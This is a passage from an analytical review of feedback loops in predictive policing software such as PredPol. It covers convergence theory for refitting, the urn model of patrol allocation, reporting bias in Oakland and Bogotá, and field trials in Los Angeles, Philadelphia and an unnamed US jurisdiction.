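Slow adjustment in crime can dampen the feedback. If crime moves only a fraction s of the way to its new level in each round, the distance from the stable forecast is multiplied by 1 − s(1 − κ), the same factor as with partial updates.

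But past crime can also add to the effect of the forecast. In an example by Brown and colleagues, the new outcome is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the previous outcome and θ is the forecast. With squared error, refitting converges only if ε is below one half, whereas the original theorem would allow any ε below 1. The limit is lower because the effects accumulate. If the forecast rises by one unit and stays there, the outcome rises by ε at first but by ε/(1 − ε) in the long run, and the long-run effect reaches 1 when ε is one half. A department that measured only the immediate effect of its patrols could therefore underestimate the feedback. The general condition is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

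One remedy is to keep each model in use until the records stop changing, and only then refit. Brown and colleagues prove that this also converges. It generally takes more rounds in total, but it can need fewer refits.

### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo let the forecaster choose at random among several models when no single stable model exists. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the records the mixture produces. In the cut-off cell, the forecaster could use 0.15 half the time and a number just below it the other half. Patrols would be present half the time, and crime would occur in 15% of weeks overall. The best single forecast for those records is 0.15, so refitting on them would change almost nothing.

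Regret is the total loss of the models a learner used minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same records. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round goes to zero whatever data it receives. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of all the models such a learner has used is stable, up to an error no larger than the learner's regret per round. This holds for any distribution map, including one with jumps. The learner has to choose each model before it sees the data that the model produces, so the chance differences between actual and expected losses average out to zero and leave only the regret.

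Refitting on the entire history is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is also a no-regret method, for any convex loss with bounded slopes. Refitting only on the latest round is not a no-regret method. In the cut-off cell, its forecast alternates between 0.1 and 0.2, with an average squared error of 0.135. A constant forecast of 0.15 would have had an average squared error of 0.1275 on the same records, and this difference never shrinks.

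The paper presents its result as a reason why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback. This is less reassuring for policing, because patrols can still come and go indefinitely under a stable mixture. The forecasts can also be worse than necessary. In the cut-off cell, the mixture has an error of 0.1275, while always forecasting 0.15 would keep the patrols in place and reduce the error to 0.0925.

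Finding a stable mixture may also take a long time. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a faster method for convex losses. The number of models it must deploy is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the paper proves that at high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case. A forecaster with a separate background rate for each of 5,000 cells would need thousands of deployments. At one a day, 5,000 deployments take more than 13 years, though a real city may be easier than the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, the average of the mixture's parameters is itself a stable model, so the department would not need to randomize.

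### Whether PredPol meets the conditions

Nobody appears to have shown that PredPol's fitting procedure meets the conditions of the convergence theorem. The simulations by Perdomo and colleagues are about loan applicants, as are those by Brown and colleagues.

PredPol probably does not meet these conditions. For a single rate m and a week with n incidents, its loss is m − n·log(m), up to a constant. In a week without incidents, this loss is linear in m, so it is not strongly convex. In a week with incidents, its slope grows without limit as m approaches zero, so it is not smooth. The full model also has a parameter for how fast an incident's effect decays. The loss need not be convex in that parameter, and expectation-maximization can stop at a fit that is only locally optimal. Farina and Perdomo show that without a convex loss, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Flagging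 a fixed number of cells also breaks the condition on sensitivity.

None of this proves that PredPol fails to settle. For a single rate, the best fit is still the average, so refitting gives b + κθ, where b and κ now describe the average number of incidents. It converges if |κ| < 1. Hardt shows more generally that the outcome depends on how the best fit responds to the model in use, and that several losses besides squared error lead to the same linear update.

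The original theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as a function of the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits policing, because officers see a map of flagged cells, not the parameters. But the result still requires the data to respond smoothly to the predictions, which is impossible when the number of flagged cells is fixed.

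Finding out whether a particular forecaster settles would require measuring how recorded crime responds to it. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed response exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They suggest reading convergence theorems as conditional statements that refitting is sensible if the response is weak enough. For crime forecasters, measuring the response would also require detailed patrol logs, which outsiders can rarely get.

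## Stable forecasts that reproduce the pattern of patrols

When refitting no longer changes the forecast, the forecast matches the records that its own use produces. But those records depend on where police look as well as on where crime happens, so a stable forecast can still provide little information about crime.

### Drug crime in Oakland

To check whether police records misrepresent crime, a researcher needs another measure of crime in the same places. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug use in Oakland, California, because health surveys collect data on it. They simulated a set of residents matching the city's demographics, called a synthetic population, and used a 2011 national drug survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. They compared these estimates with police records of drug crime from 2010.

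Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and varied mainly with population density, but the police records clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. This part of the study had no feedback, so the algorithm's forecasts only reproduced the pattern in the old records.

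They then added feedback by increasing the number of crimes observed in a square by 20% whenever the algorithm flagged it, and including the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates of flagged and unflagged squares grew, compared with a run without the extra crimes. The 20% was an assumption, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real department.

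The Markup points out that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol had a more basic objection, that it does not forecast drug crime. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that the company has stated that it leaves out drug offenses and traffic citations and uses no arrest data.

Lum replied to such objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and Lum considers these data very similar to the data PredPol uses. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because it allowed an independent check, but their argument was about police records in general. If police attention or residents' willingness to report varies between neighborhoods, records of any type of crime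 will be biased, and an algorithm will not remove the bias.

Another objection was that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings.

The general argument is sound, but the 200-fold gap tells us little about crimes such as burglary, which victims often report themselves.

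### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to explain how the feedback works. It has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colors, and each ball stands for one recorded incident in the area of that color. Every day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching area.
2. The officer discovers an incident there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
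3. The department puts the ball back. If the officer discovered an incident, it also adds a new ball of the same color.

A's share of the balls is therefore both the forecast for A and the chance that the officer goes there. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model assumes that officers find crime at exactly the true rate wherever they go, which favors the forecaster.

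**Equal crime rates.** Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and 70% of patrols go to A. About 70% of discovered incidents will then come from A, which seems to confirm that A has 70% of the crime. The same would happen with any other share, such as 20% or 95%, so retraining on these records doesn't move the forecast towards the correct answer of 50%.

The long-run share of A balls depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with n_A A balls and n_B B balls, this share is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters n_A and n_B. Its mean is n_A/(n_A + n_B), and the distribution gets narrower as the starting numbers grow. The crime rate affects only how quickly new balls arrive.

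A longer record makes the urn model's forecast steadier but no more accurate. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run share is equally likely. If it starts with 6 balls for A and 4 for B, there is a 95% chance that A's share ends up between 30% and 86%. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If they had the same true crime rate, an urn with those starting numbers would almost certainly settle within a few points of 62%, rather than near the true 50%.

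If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52.4% of the crime. When patrols are split equally, they record 11 incidents in B for every 10 in A. B's share of the balls rises, so it gets more patrols and an even larger share of the records. At any split, the ratio of B's new records to A's is 1.1 times the ratio of their patrols. B's share can therefore settle only at 0 or 100%, and any patrols in B push it towards 100%.

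This limit can take extremely long to reach. If we average out the randomness, an urn with equal starting numbers needs about 86 times as many B balls as it started with before B gets 60% of the patrols, and about 31 billion times as many before B gets 90%. A department with a long record and such similar areas would in practice stay close to its starting split.

The process is faster when the areas differ more in crime and when the forecaster discards old data sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas above, using rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day estimated from drug use. After every round, they removed each ball with a probability of 1% to imitate PredPol's limited training window. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, the simulations moved towards sending every patrol to the area with more incidents, although its share in proportion to incidents would have been 56.7%.

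They got the same result when they paired the busiest area with a randomly chosen one. Police records contained 609 incidents in the busiest area and 7 in the other, so the busiest area had 99% of the total. Estimated drug use implied a share of only 61%.

### Adding reported incidents

Residents also report crime in areas without a patrol, which should limit the feedback. To model this, Ensign and colleagues combine discovered and reported incidents using the weights described earlier, and assume that residents report incidents at the true crime rate.

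Take the two Oakland areas with equal weights, and let x be the share of patrols that go to A. Each day, the average additions to the urn are

A: ½ × 3.69x + ½ × 3.69 = 1.845 + 1.845x

B: ½ × 2.82(1 − x) + ½ × 2.82 = 2.82 − 1.41x

The share settles where A's part of the additions equals x:

x = (1.845 + 1.845x)/(4.665 + 0.435x)

Multiplying out gives 0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0, which has the solutions 0.599 and −7.08. A share cannot be negative, so A gets 59.9% of the patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

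(The paper's closed formula always subtracts the square root, which is right only if B has more discovered crime than A. In this example it would give −7.08.)

The error grows quickly as discovered incidents get more weight:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.8 | 68.3% |
| 0.95 | 86.4% |
| 1 | 100% |

For data that come mainly from residents, the error may be small. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and police at the scene about 6%. If discovered incidents make up 6% of the records in the Oakland example, the share settles at 57.1%, less than half a percentage point too high. Runaway feedback from discovered incidents is therefore a danger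 mainly for offenses that police discover themselves. This conclusion holds only if residents in both areas report the same fraction of crimes, which they often do not.

### How the urn relates to refitting

The urn keeps adding to the old counts, whereas repeated refitting in the strict sense uses only the data collected under the latest model. The urn also chooses each day's patrol by a random draw, while PredPol flags the highest-scoring cells.

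Even so, the urn's possible limits are stable forecasts. Suppose the software forecasts the probability that the next recorded incident will come from A. The forecast that best fits a set of records is A's share of them. A forecast of x is therefore stable if splitting patrols according to x produces records in which A's share is x. This condition is the equation solved above.

Suppose a department starts with equal patrols in the two Oakland areas and refits on each round's records alone, with equal weights and no random variation. A's share goes from 50% to 56.7%, then to 58.9%, 59.6% and 59.8%, and settles at 59.9%. The first refit is exactly right because the department collected its data under equal patrols. Later refits move away from that answer, and the final forecast of 59.9% is wrong even though it is perfectly calibrated.

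When the data include only discovered incidents, refitting in this way also leads to the urn's limits. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share rises from 50% to 72% after ten refits and 99% after fifty. This is much faster than in the urn because there are no old records to outweigh the new ones. Sending every patrol to A is stable too, since B then produces no records, but if B gets even a few patrols, refitting shifts patrols toward B.

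If the crime rates are equal, every share of patrols is stable, and whether the share settles depends on whether the department accumulates counts. In the urn, which does accumulate them, each new ball changes the share less than the one before, so the share eventually stops moving. If a department refits only on the latest records, chance keeps moving the share until one area has all the patrols. With 100 incidents per round and an equal start, this takes about 140 rounds on average.

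### Simulations with PredPol's formula

Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol's own model, using Lum and Isaac's code and data. On each simulated day, the model trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a rate for each of two areas. The officer went to one of them with probability proportional to its predicted rate. The researchers ran 300 one-year simulations.

With only discovered incidents, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not approach the correct shares. Adding many reported incidents did not remove the problem. One year is too short to show where the model would settle, but the department would have been sending officers to the wrong places during that year.

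Chapman and colleagues (2022) ran PredPol's model on artificial crimes scattered evenly and at random, according to Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. Patrols went to the ten highest-ranked regions each day, and clear hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days, but none appeared without feedback. Semsar and colleagues question whether the model caused the hot spots, because any method that sends police to only ten regions would concentrate patrols.

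Their own simulation used real crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol with ordinary hot spot policing. They represented hot spot policing with two density maps, which smooth past incidents into a map of crime. One covered the previous month and the other a longer history that started at one year. They tested eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reported incidents, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each setting ran 20 times over 300 days. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the same neighborhood, and in the settings with reports, residents reported 40% of crimes.

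On average, police following PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. PredPol also usually distributed police more evenly relative to crime. But under PredPol this distribution became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six under the monthly map and three under the longer one. Replacing PredPol with a simple crime map would therefore not remove the feedback, although a longer memory seems to slow it.

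The bias shifted patrols towards Black neighborhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighborhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. The shift was also less steady than in the urn model, because changes in reported crime sometimes drew patrols to new areas. Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete list of crimes and assumed that patrols do not deter crime, so these results are better evidence about how the algorithms behave than about Baltimore.

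### Down-weighting discovered incidents

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data on discovered incidents for where patrols were sent. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, an incident in A is nine times as likely to be discovered as one in B, so the department should discard 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

In the urn model, the department does this by drawing a second ball after it discovers an incident and recording the incident only if the two colors differ. New A balls arrive at the rate x × λ_A × (1 − x) and new B balls at the rate (1 − x) × λ_B × x, where λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. The patrol shares, x and 1 − x, cancel out, so the ratio of new A balls to new B balls is the ratio of the crime rates.

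A department can also keep every incident and divide it by the probability of a patrol. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and have long used it for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. Here are both versions for two areas with the same crime rate of 10% over 1,000 days:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Discovered incidents | 90 | 10 |
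| Incidents left after discarding | 9 | 9 |
| Weighted total | 90/0.9 = 100 | 10/0.1 = 100 |

The raw records suggest that A has nine times as much crime. Either correction shows that the areas are equal.

Reported incidents don't depend on patrols in this model, so they need no such discount. For mixed data, Ensign and colleagues correct the discovered incidents and count reports from the unvisited area at full weight. To do this, a department has to know whether each incident was reported or discovered.

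The repair adjusts the data, so a department could use it without changing PredPol's internal workings. In the simulations, the corrected urns approached the true shares, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct values.

Weighting cannot remove the noise in B's estimate, because its total of 100 still rests on ten incidents. The noise is worse with thousands of cells, where a cell might get a patrol in only one shift out of 1,000 and a single discovered incident there would count as 1,000. If a cell never gets a patrol, the method cannot estimate its crime rate from discovered incidents. A department whose forecaster always flags the highest-scoring cells would therefore need to send some patrols elsewhere and know how often it did so, but good patrol logs are rare.

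The repair also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere. Semsar and colleagues note that officers may be more vigilant in a place that the software has flagged. If this led them to discover 108 incidents in A instead of 90, the weighted totals would be 120 and 100, and A would wrongly appear to have 20% more crime, because the weights correct for the number of patrols but not for how vigilant officers are on them.

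If patrols deter crime, the weighted total estimates how much crime there would be with an officer always present. A department deciding where patrols are needed would want to know how much there would be without patrols, which may be much more.

### Unequal crime reporting

Ensign and colleagues warn that their repair might not work if reported incidents do not track actual crime. Akpinar and colleagues isolated this problem in a simulation with no discovered incidents and no feedback from patrols.

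Researchers used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of crime victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched each district's population and rate of victimization, and kept only the share that residents would have reported. They then trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of these reports and used it to pick the 50 one-kilometer grid squares with the highest predicted risk each day.

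The model predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, but 126.1% in Kennedy, where they reported 28%. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime to become a hot spot as a cell in Kennedy. A simple moving average of past crime gave similar results, so the bias came from the data more than from PredPol's formula.

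If two areas have equal crime but reporting rates of 28% and 13%, the first produces 68% of the reports. If patrols affect neither crime nor reporting, a forecast of 68% for the first area is stable from the first fit, so refitting would not help. The repair for discovered incidents would also leave the forecast unchanged, because there are none to correct.

To correct for underreporting, Akpinar and colleagues divided the forecast for each cell by its district's reporting rate. This gave roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong cells. With a reporting rate of 13%, a cell with ten crimes a month might produce no reports one month and three the next. Dividing by 0.13 turns these into estimates of 0 and 23. Reporting also varies within districts, and measuring it for every cell would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. Existing surveys usually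 ask where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

The bias does not always work against poor neighborhoods. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and in the simulation there was no simple link between a district's wealth and the error in its forecast. Reporting rates also differ by offense. Akpinar and colleagues cite US figures for 2018, when victims reported 63% of robberies but only 38% of simple assaults.

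Policing may also affect reporting. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews evidence that residents are more willing to report crime if they see the police as legitimate. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents, particularly in Black neighborhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. They also cite evidence that people report less after officers stop or otherwise approach them. If heavy patrols reduce the reporting rate from 40% to 30% in a cell with 100 burglaries, recorded burglaries fall from 40 to 30. A forecaster would treat this as a fall in crime, and so might a department that hoped its patrols were working.

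More data of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 1.8 million crime records across 1,058 regions of Mexico City to find regions whose records differed from those of otherwise similar ones. A city can use this method to choose where to investigate further, but the paper stresses that it does not measure underreporting. That would require independent evidence, such as victim surveys.

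Police visits could supply some of this evidence. *Modelling underreported spatio-temporal crime events* (Riascos Villegas, Ñungo and colleagues, 2023) proposes sending police to up to 10% of a city's cells each day. The algorithm favors cells with high estimated crime but gives a bonus to cells that police have rarely visited. Police findings from these visits provide an estimate of true crime, and comparing it with residents' reports gives a reporting rate for each cell.

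In a test based on crime data from Bogotá, the estimated reporting rates were within 0.2 of the actual rates in almost all cells after 1,000 rounds, or nearly three years of daily patrols. This is not very precise, given that the rates in the district survey differed by at most 0.2. The method also assumes that police learn of every crime in the cells they visit and that their visits do not affect the amount of crime there. The researchers call the first assumption strong.

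## What field studies show about how forecasts change crime and crime records

The Oakland and Baltimore simulations relied on assumptions about how crime records respond to patrols. The sign of the response strength κ determines the direction of the feedback, and its size determines whether refitting settles. κ is hard to measure in a real city because the software flags cells that already have a lot of crime, so simply comparing flagged and unflagged cells would make patrols appear to cause crime.

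### A natural experiment with PredPol

Jabri found a way around this problem in the unnamed US jurisdiction described earlier. On 20 November 2019, the police department added residential and commercial burglary to the crime types behind its day-shift forecasts. Officers then received a new list of cells, but PredPol kept computing the old list without sending it to anyone. Cells on the old list were therefore high-risk by the same standard before and after the change, but officers had instructions to patrol all of them only before it. Comparing recorded crime in these cells between the two periods estimates the effect of flagging a cell.

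The official in charge of PredPol told Jabri that the change happened randomly. Officers saw the same "All Crimes" label on their maps as before, so they had little reason to behave differently. The analysis accounts separately for cells that were on both lists. It also compares each cell with itself at other times, adjusts for recent crime in the cell and, in its fullest version, removes changes that affected a whole police district. The data cover 8,224 cells over 286 day shifts.

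The table shows the results per 1,000 flagged cells per shift:

| Recorded outcome | Estimated effect of flagging | Average in flagged cells |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | −2.9 to −3.1 | 9.3 |
| The same crimes, with the eight adjacent cells included | −4.8 | 25.3 |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.51 to +0.58 | 0.49 |
| Traffic incidents | +0.78 | 1.7 |

Jabri describes the fall in serious crime as nearly 30%, but if the average of 9.3 already includes the effect of patrols, the reduction from the level without them is closer to a quarter. The fall grew when the adjacent cells were included. It would have shrunk if offenders had moved into those cells, so there is no sign of displacement over that distance.

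Calls about shots fired went up. Jabri takes this as evidence that officers went to the flagged cells, since they may have heard gunfire and called it in themselves. Residents may also be more likely to call when police are nearby. Either way, recorded calls rose with no sign of more shootings. The estimated increase is larger than the average number of such calls, so its exact size is hard to take literally. The evidence on traffic incidents is weaker, with an estimate significant only at the 10% level.

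### How much weight the estimates can bear

The estimate for serious crime is imprecise. In the fullest version, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to 5.8 fewer crimes per 1,000 flagged cells. The evidence that serious crime fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it fell, though the reduction is only just statistically significant.

Jabri also had no data on where officers went. The study therefore measures the effect of telling officers to patrol a cell, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of an actual patrol. The effect of the instruction is arguably more useful for understanding the feedback loop, because a forecast can affect the records only through what officers do with it.

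Season is another limitation, because all the cells that PredPol flagged but did not send to officers date from late November to the end of February. Removing district-wide changes corrects for a general winter dip in crime, but not for a dip that is deeper in high-risk cells.

As a check, Jabri compared cells that narrowly made the list of 24 in each district with cells that narrowly missed it. PredPol's risk scores were not available, so Jabri trained a neural network to predict which cells the software had flagged and used its output as a substitute score. This method estimated a reduction of 5.0 crimes per 1,000, or 64% of the average. The estimate has the same sign as the main result, but its size may be unreliable. The network was right about 92% of the time, and Jabri dropped the cells it got wrong, which probably include many of the borderline cells that the comparison depends on.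 The standard errors also do not account for the uncertainty in the substitute score.

The study is still a working paper and covers only one jurisdiction. A later version by Jabri, dated March 2023, reports the same estimates for crime, shots fired and traffic.

### The Los Angeles trial

Randomized trials avoid some of these problems, because chance decides who gets the forecasts. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports on a trial that covered 510 days across three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, the algorithm that became PredPol and a human crime analyst both drew up a map of 20 cells per shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The two kinds of map looked alike, and officers did not know that there were two.

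The main result was a 7.4% reduction in burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles. Mohler and colleagues based this figure on how daily crime varied with the number of minutes officers spent in the flagged cells, not on a comparison between algorithm days and analyst days. On algorithm days, every 1,000 additional minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week than the 58.2 estimated if officers had spent no time in those cells.

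The draw randomized the maps but not the patrol minutes. Officers went to flagged cells when they had spare time, and they have less of it on days with many burglaries. Days with more crime would therefore have fewer patrol minutes even if patrols had no effect, so the 7.4% estimate may overstate deterrence.

Comparing the two kinds of day directly avoids this problem and shows very little difference. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. (The published totals for Southwest, the third division, leave out some shifts.) Officers patrolled flagged cells on both kinds of day, so the similar figures don't mean that patrols failed to deter crime. The estimated 3.5% reduction on analyst days was not statistically significant. A four-percentage-point advantage for the algorithm would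 amount to only about 14 crimes in Foothill, well within the range of chance. Brantingham and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the original study, later acknowledged that the data are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

Besides Brantingham and Mohler, three of the original study's authors had ties to PredPol, as members of its advisory board.

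### The Philadelphia trial

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested a different product, HunchLab, in which they had no financial stake. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about the flagged cells at roll call and were asked to pay attention to them when they could. The second group also got a marked police car that did little except patrol those cells, and the third got an unmarked car instead. The fourth group, the control, had no access to the software. The experiment targeted property crime for three months, then randomly reassigned the districts and targeted violent crime for another three months.

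HunchLab flagged three cells in each district for an eight-hour shift each day. Officers could hardly patrol one block without driving through the streets around it, so the researchers counted crimes in the flagged cells and the cells next to them.

Property crime was 31% lower in districts with marked cars than in the control districts, but the difference was far from statistically significant (95% interval from 73% lower to 78% higher). In the eight hours after the patrols ended, districts with marked cars were also about 40% less likely to have a property crime in these areas, but this difference was not significant either. Roll-call briefings and unmarked cars made no noticeable difference to property crime. Violent crime was higher in all three groups than in the control districts, by 4% to 56%, but again not significantly.

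The main difficulty was that there was little crime to prevent. Over the property phase, the five control districts together had 68 property crimes in the areas the researchers counted. In the violent crime phase, there were 24 violent crimes. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates the evidence for crime programs, rates the experiment "No Effects." "No effects found" would be more accurate, because the intervals are wide enough to include both a large reduction in property crime and no reduction.

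The trial still provides evidence about κ, which depends partly on how much patrol time a forecast moves. The Philadelphia police deliberately varied that amount. Every treated district received forecasts from the same software, but a briefing at roll call probably moved much less patrol time than a dedicated car did. The property crime estimates are weak evidence that this difference in staffing changed κ.

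### Arrests

The findings of the two studies of PredPol's effect on arrests seem to conflict on race. Brantingham and colleagues found that the shares of Black, Latino and white people arrested in Los Angeles did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Jabri found that flagging a cell affected Black and white people differently.

For serious violent crime, Jabri estimates that flagging reduced arrests of white people from 0.41 to 0.08 per 1,000 cells, while arrests of Black people hardly changed, from 0.99 to 0.91. The difference between these effects is significant only at the 10% level within the flagged cells, but including adjacent cells makes it clearer. Traffic arrests of Black people appeared to rise, with no clear change for white people. For serious property crime, Jabri found no evidence of unequal effects.

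These findings can both be true, because the studies make different comparisons. In Los Angeles, officers had a map of flagged cells every day, so the trial only tests whether arrests differ between an algorithm's map and an analyst's. If both maps had the same unequal effect, the trial would show no difference. Jabri compares cells that officers were told to patrol with similar cells they were not, which comes closer to measuring the effect of using forecasts at all.

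In all three Los Angeles divisions, flagged cells had about twice as many arrests on algorithm days as on analyst days, while total arrests in each division stayed the same or fell slightly. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's choice of cells with more crime. Arrests per crime were about equal in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%), so the doubling is not good evidence that officers became more vigilant in flagged cells. The algorithm's choices still moved arrests from one set of cells to another, and a forecaster refit on arrests would learn from that shift.

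### Forecast accuracy with and without patrols

Patrols make it hard to tell how accurate a forecast was, because when a predicted crime doesn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking forecasts that nobody acted on.

In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues tested an algorithm's crime map and an analyst's, scoring each on days when officers had the other map. The hit rate was the share of recorded crimes that fell in a map's flagged cells. It was 4.7% for the algorithm and 2.1% for the analyst, while cells chosen at random would have contained about 1%. In two English police divisions where officers saw neither map, the algorithm's hit rate was 9.8% in one and 6.8% in the other, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst.

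In Southwest, the same algorithm's hit rate was 4.7% (46 of 986 crimes) on days without patrols and 3.9% (38 of 981) on days when officers used its map. Mohler and colleagues expected a drop, because patrols should prevent some of the crimes that the algorithm predicts. However, chance could easily produce a difference this small. In the theory's terms, the hit rate on days without patrols corresponds to decoupled risk, and the rate on days with patrols is closer to performative risk.

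A more recent check, by reporters rather than developers, appears much less favorable. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 PredPol forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift. For burglary, the success rate was 0.1%.

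The Markup's figure is the share of forecasts that were followed by a crime, whereas the hit rate is the share of crimes that fell in flagged cells. The Los Angeles algorithm would also have scored low by The Markup's measure. On the 117 days when officers in Southwest did not have its map, it flagged 4,680 cells (40 a day), and 46 crimes occurred in them, a rate of about 1%. In Jabri's city, flagged cells had 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 shifts, which is also about 1%.

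We should expect a low success rate when each forecast covers a single block and a single shift. Plainfield received about 80 forecasts a day and never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in one day, so most forecasts were bound to fail. Judging the software would require comparing it with another way of choosing the same number of cells. The low rate does show that even a cell the software ranks as high-risk will probably have no crime during the shift.

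Plainfield also had almost no feedback. Police vehicles visited only 129 of 23,760 forecast locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidental. PredPol's website quoted a former sergeant who claimed to train more than 100 officers to patrol the forecast locations, but the vehicle data fit the officials' account better. If officers ignore the forecasts, κ is zero no matter how strongly patrols deter crime.

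### One forecaster with two directions of feedback

The field studies suggest that κ is negative for offenses that patrols deter and victims report, such as burglary, robbery and car theft. Jabri's study provides the best evidence for this, and the two trials also suggest it for property crime, though inconclusively. κ is probably positive for records that depend on someone being there to notice, but there is less evidence for this, mainly Jabri's estimates for shots fired and traffic incidents.

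In Jabri's city, PredPol's inputs included robberies, assaults and car thefts, which fell when it flagged a cell, and calls about shots fired, which rose. PredPol's formula gives every included incident the same weight, so the sign of κ for a cell depends on its mix of incidents.

Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose patrols prevent a quarter of serious crimes and double the number of shots-fired calls. Two cells have the following records over 1,000 shifts:

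| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crimes without patrols | 12 | 4 |
| Shots-fired calls without patrols | 0 | 6 |
| Total without patrols | 12 | 10 |
| Total with patrols | 9 | 3 + 12 = 15 |

The department has one patrol and sends it to the cell with the higher total in the latest records. It starts with A, which has 12 crimes to B's 10. The patrol reduces A's total to 9, which is below B's, so the department moves it to B. There it raises the total to 15, while A's returns to 12, so the patrol stays in B permanently. But A has three times as much serious crime, and a patrol there would prevent three crimes, compared with one in B.

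With these assumptions, κ is positive in any cell where shots-fired calls make up more than a fifth of the incidents. Such calls made up only about 5% of the combined total in the average flagged cell in Jabri's data, so deterrence probably dominated in the city as a whole. A few cells with frequent gunfire could still behave like B, and an analyst who measured only the citywide average would miss them.

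### From the effect of a flag to the distribution map

None of these studies measured the full distribution map, which covers every possible model. Jabri estimated the average effect of one change, from unflagged to flagged, in one city. The trials estimated the effects of particular forecast maps and patrol tactics.

Jabri's numbers allow a very rough estimate of κ. Serious crime averages 9.3 per 1,000 shifts in flagged cells and 1.7 across all the cells in the data. If these averages stand in for the forecasts, forecasts for flagged cells are about 7.6 above the average. Flagging lowers crime by 2.9, which gives a κ of about −0.4, and the confidence interval for the effect gives a range from zero to about −0.8. If the response were a straight line, refitting would settle for any κ in that range. But the real response jumps at the cutoff for the 24th cell, and an average effect cannot provide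 the sensitivity ε, because ε limits the largest response.

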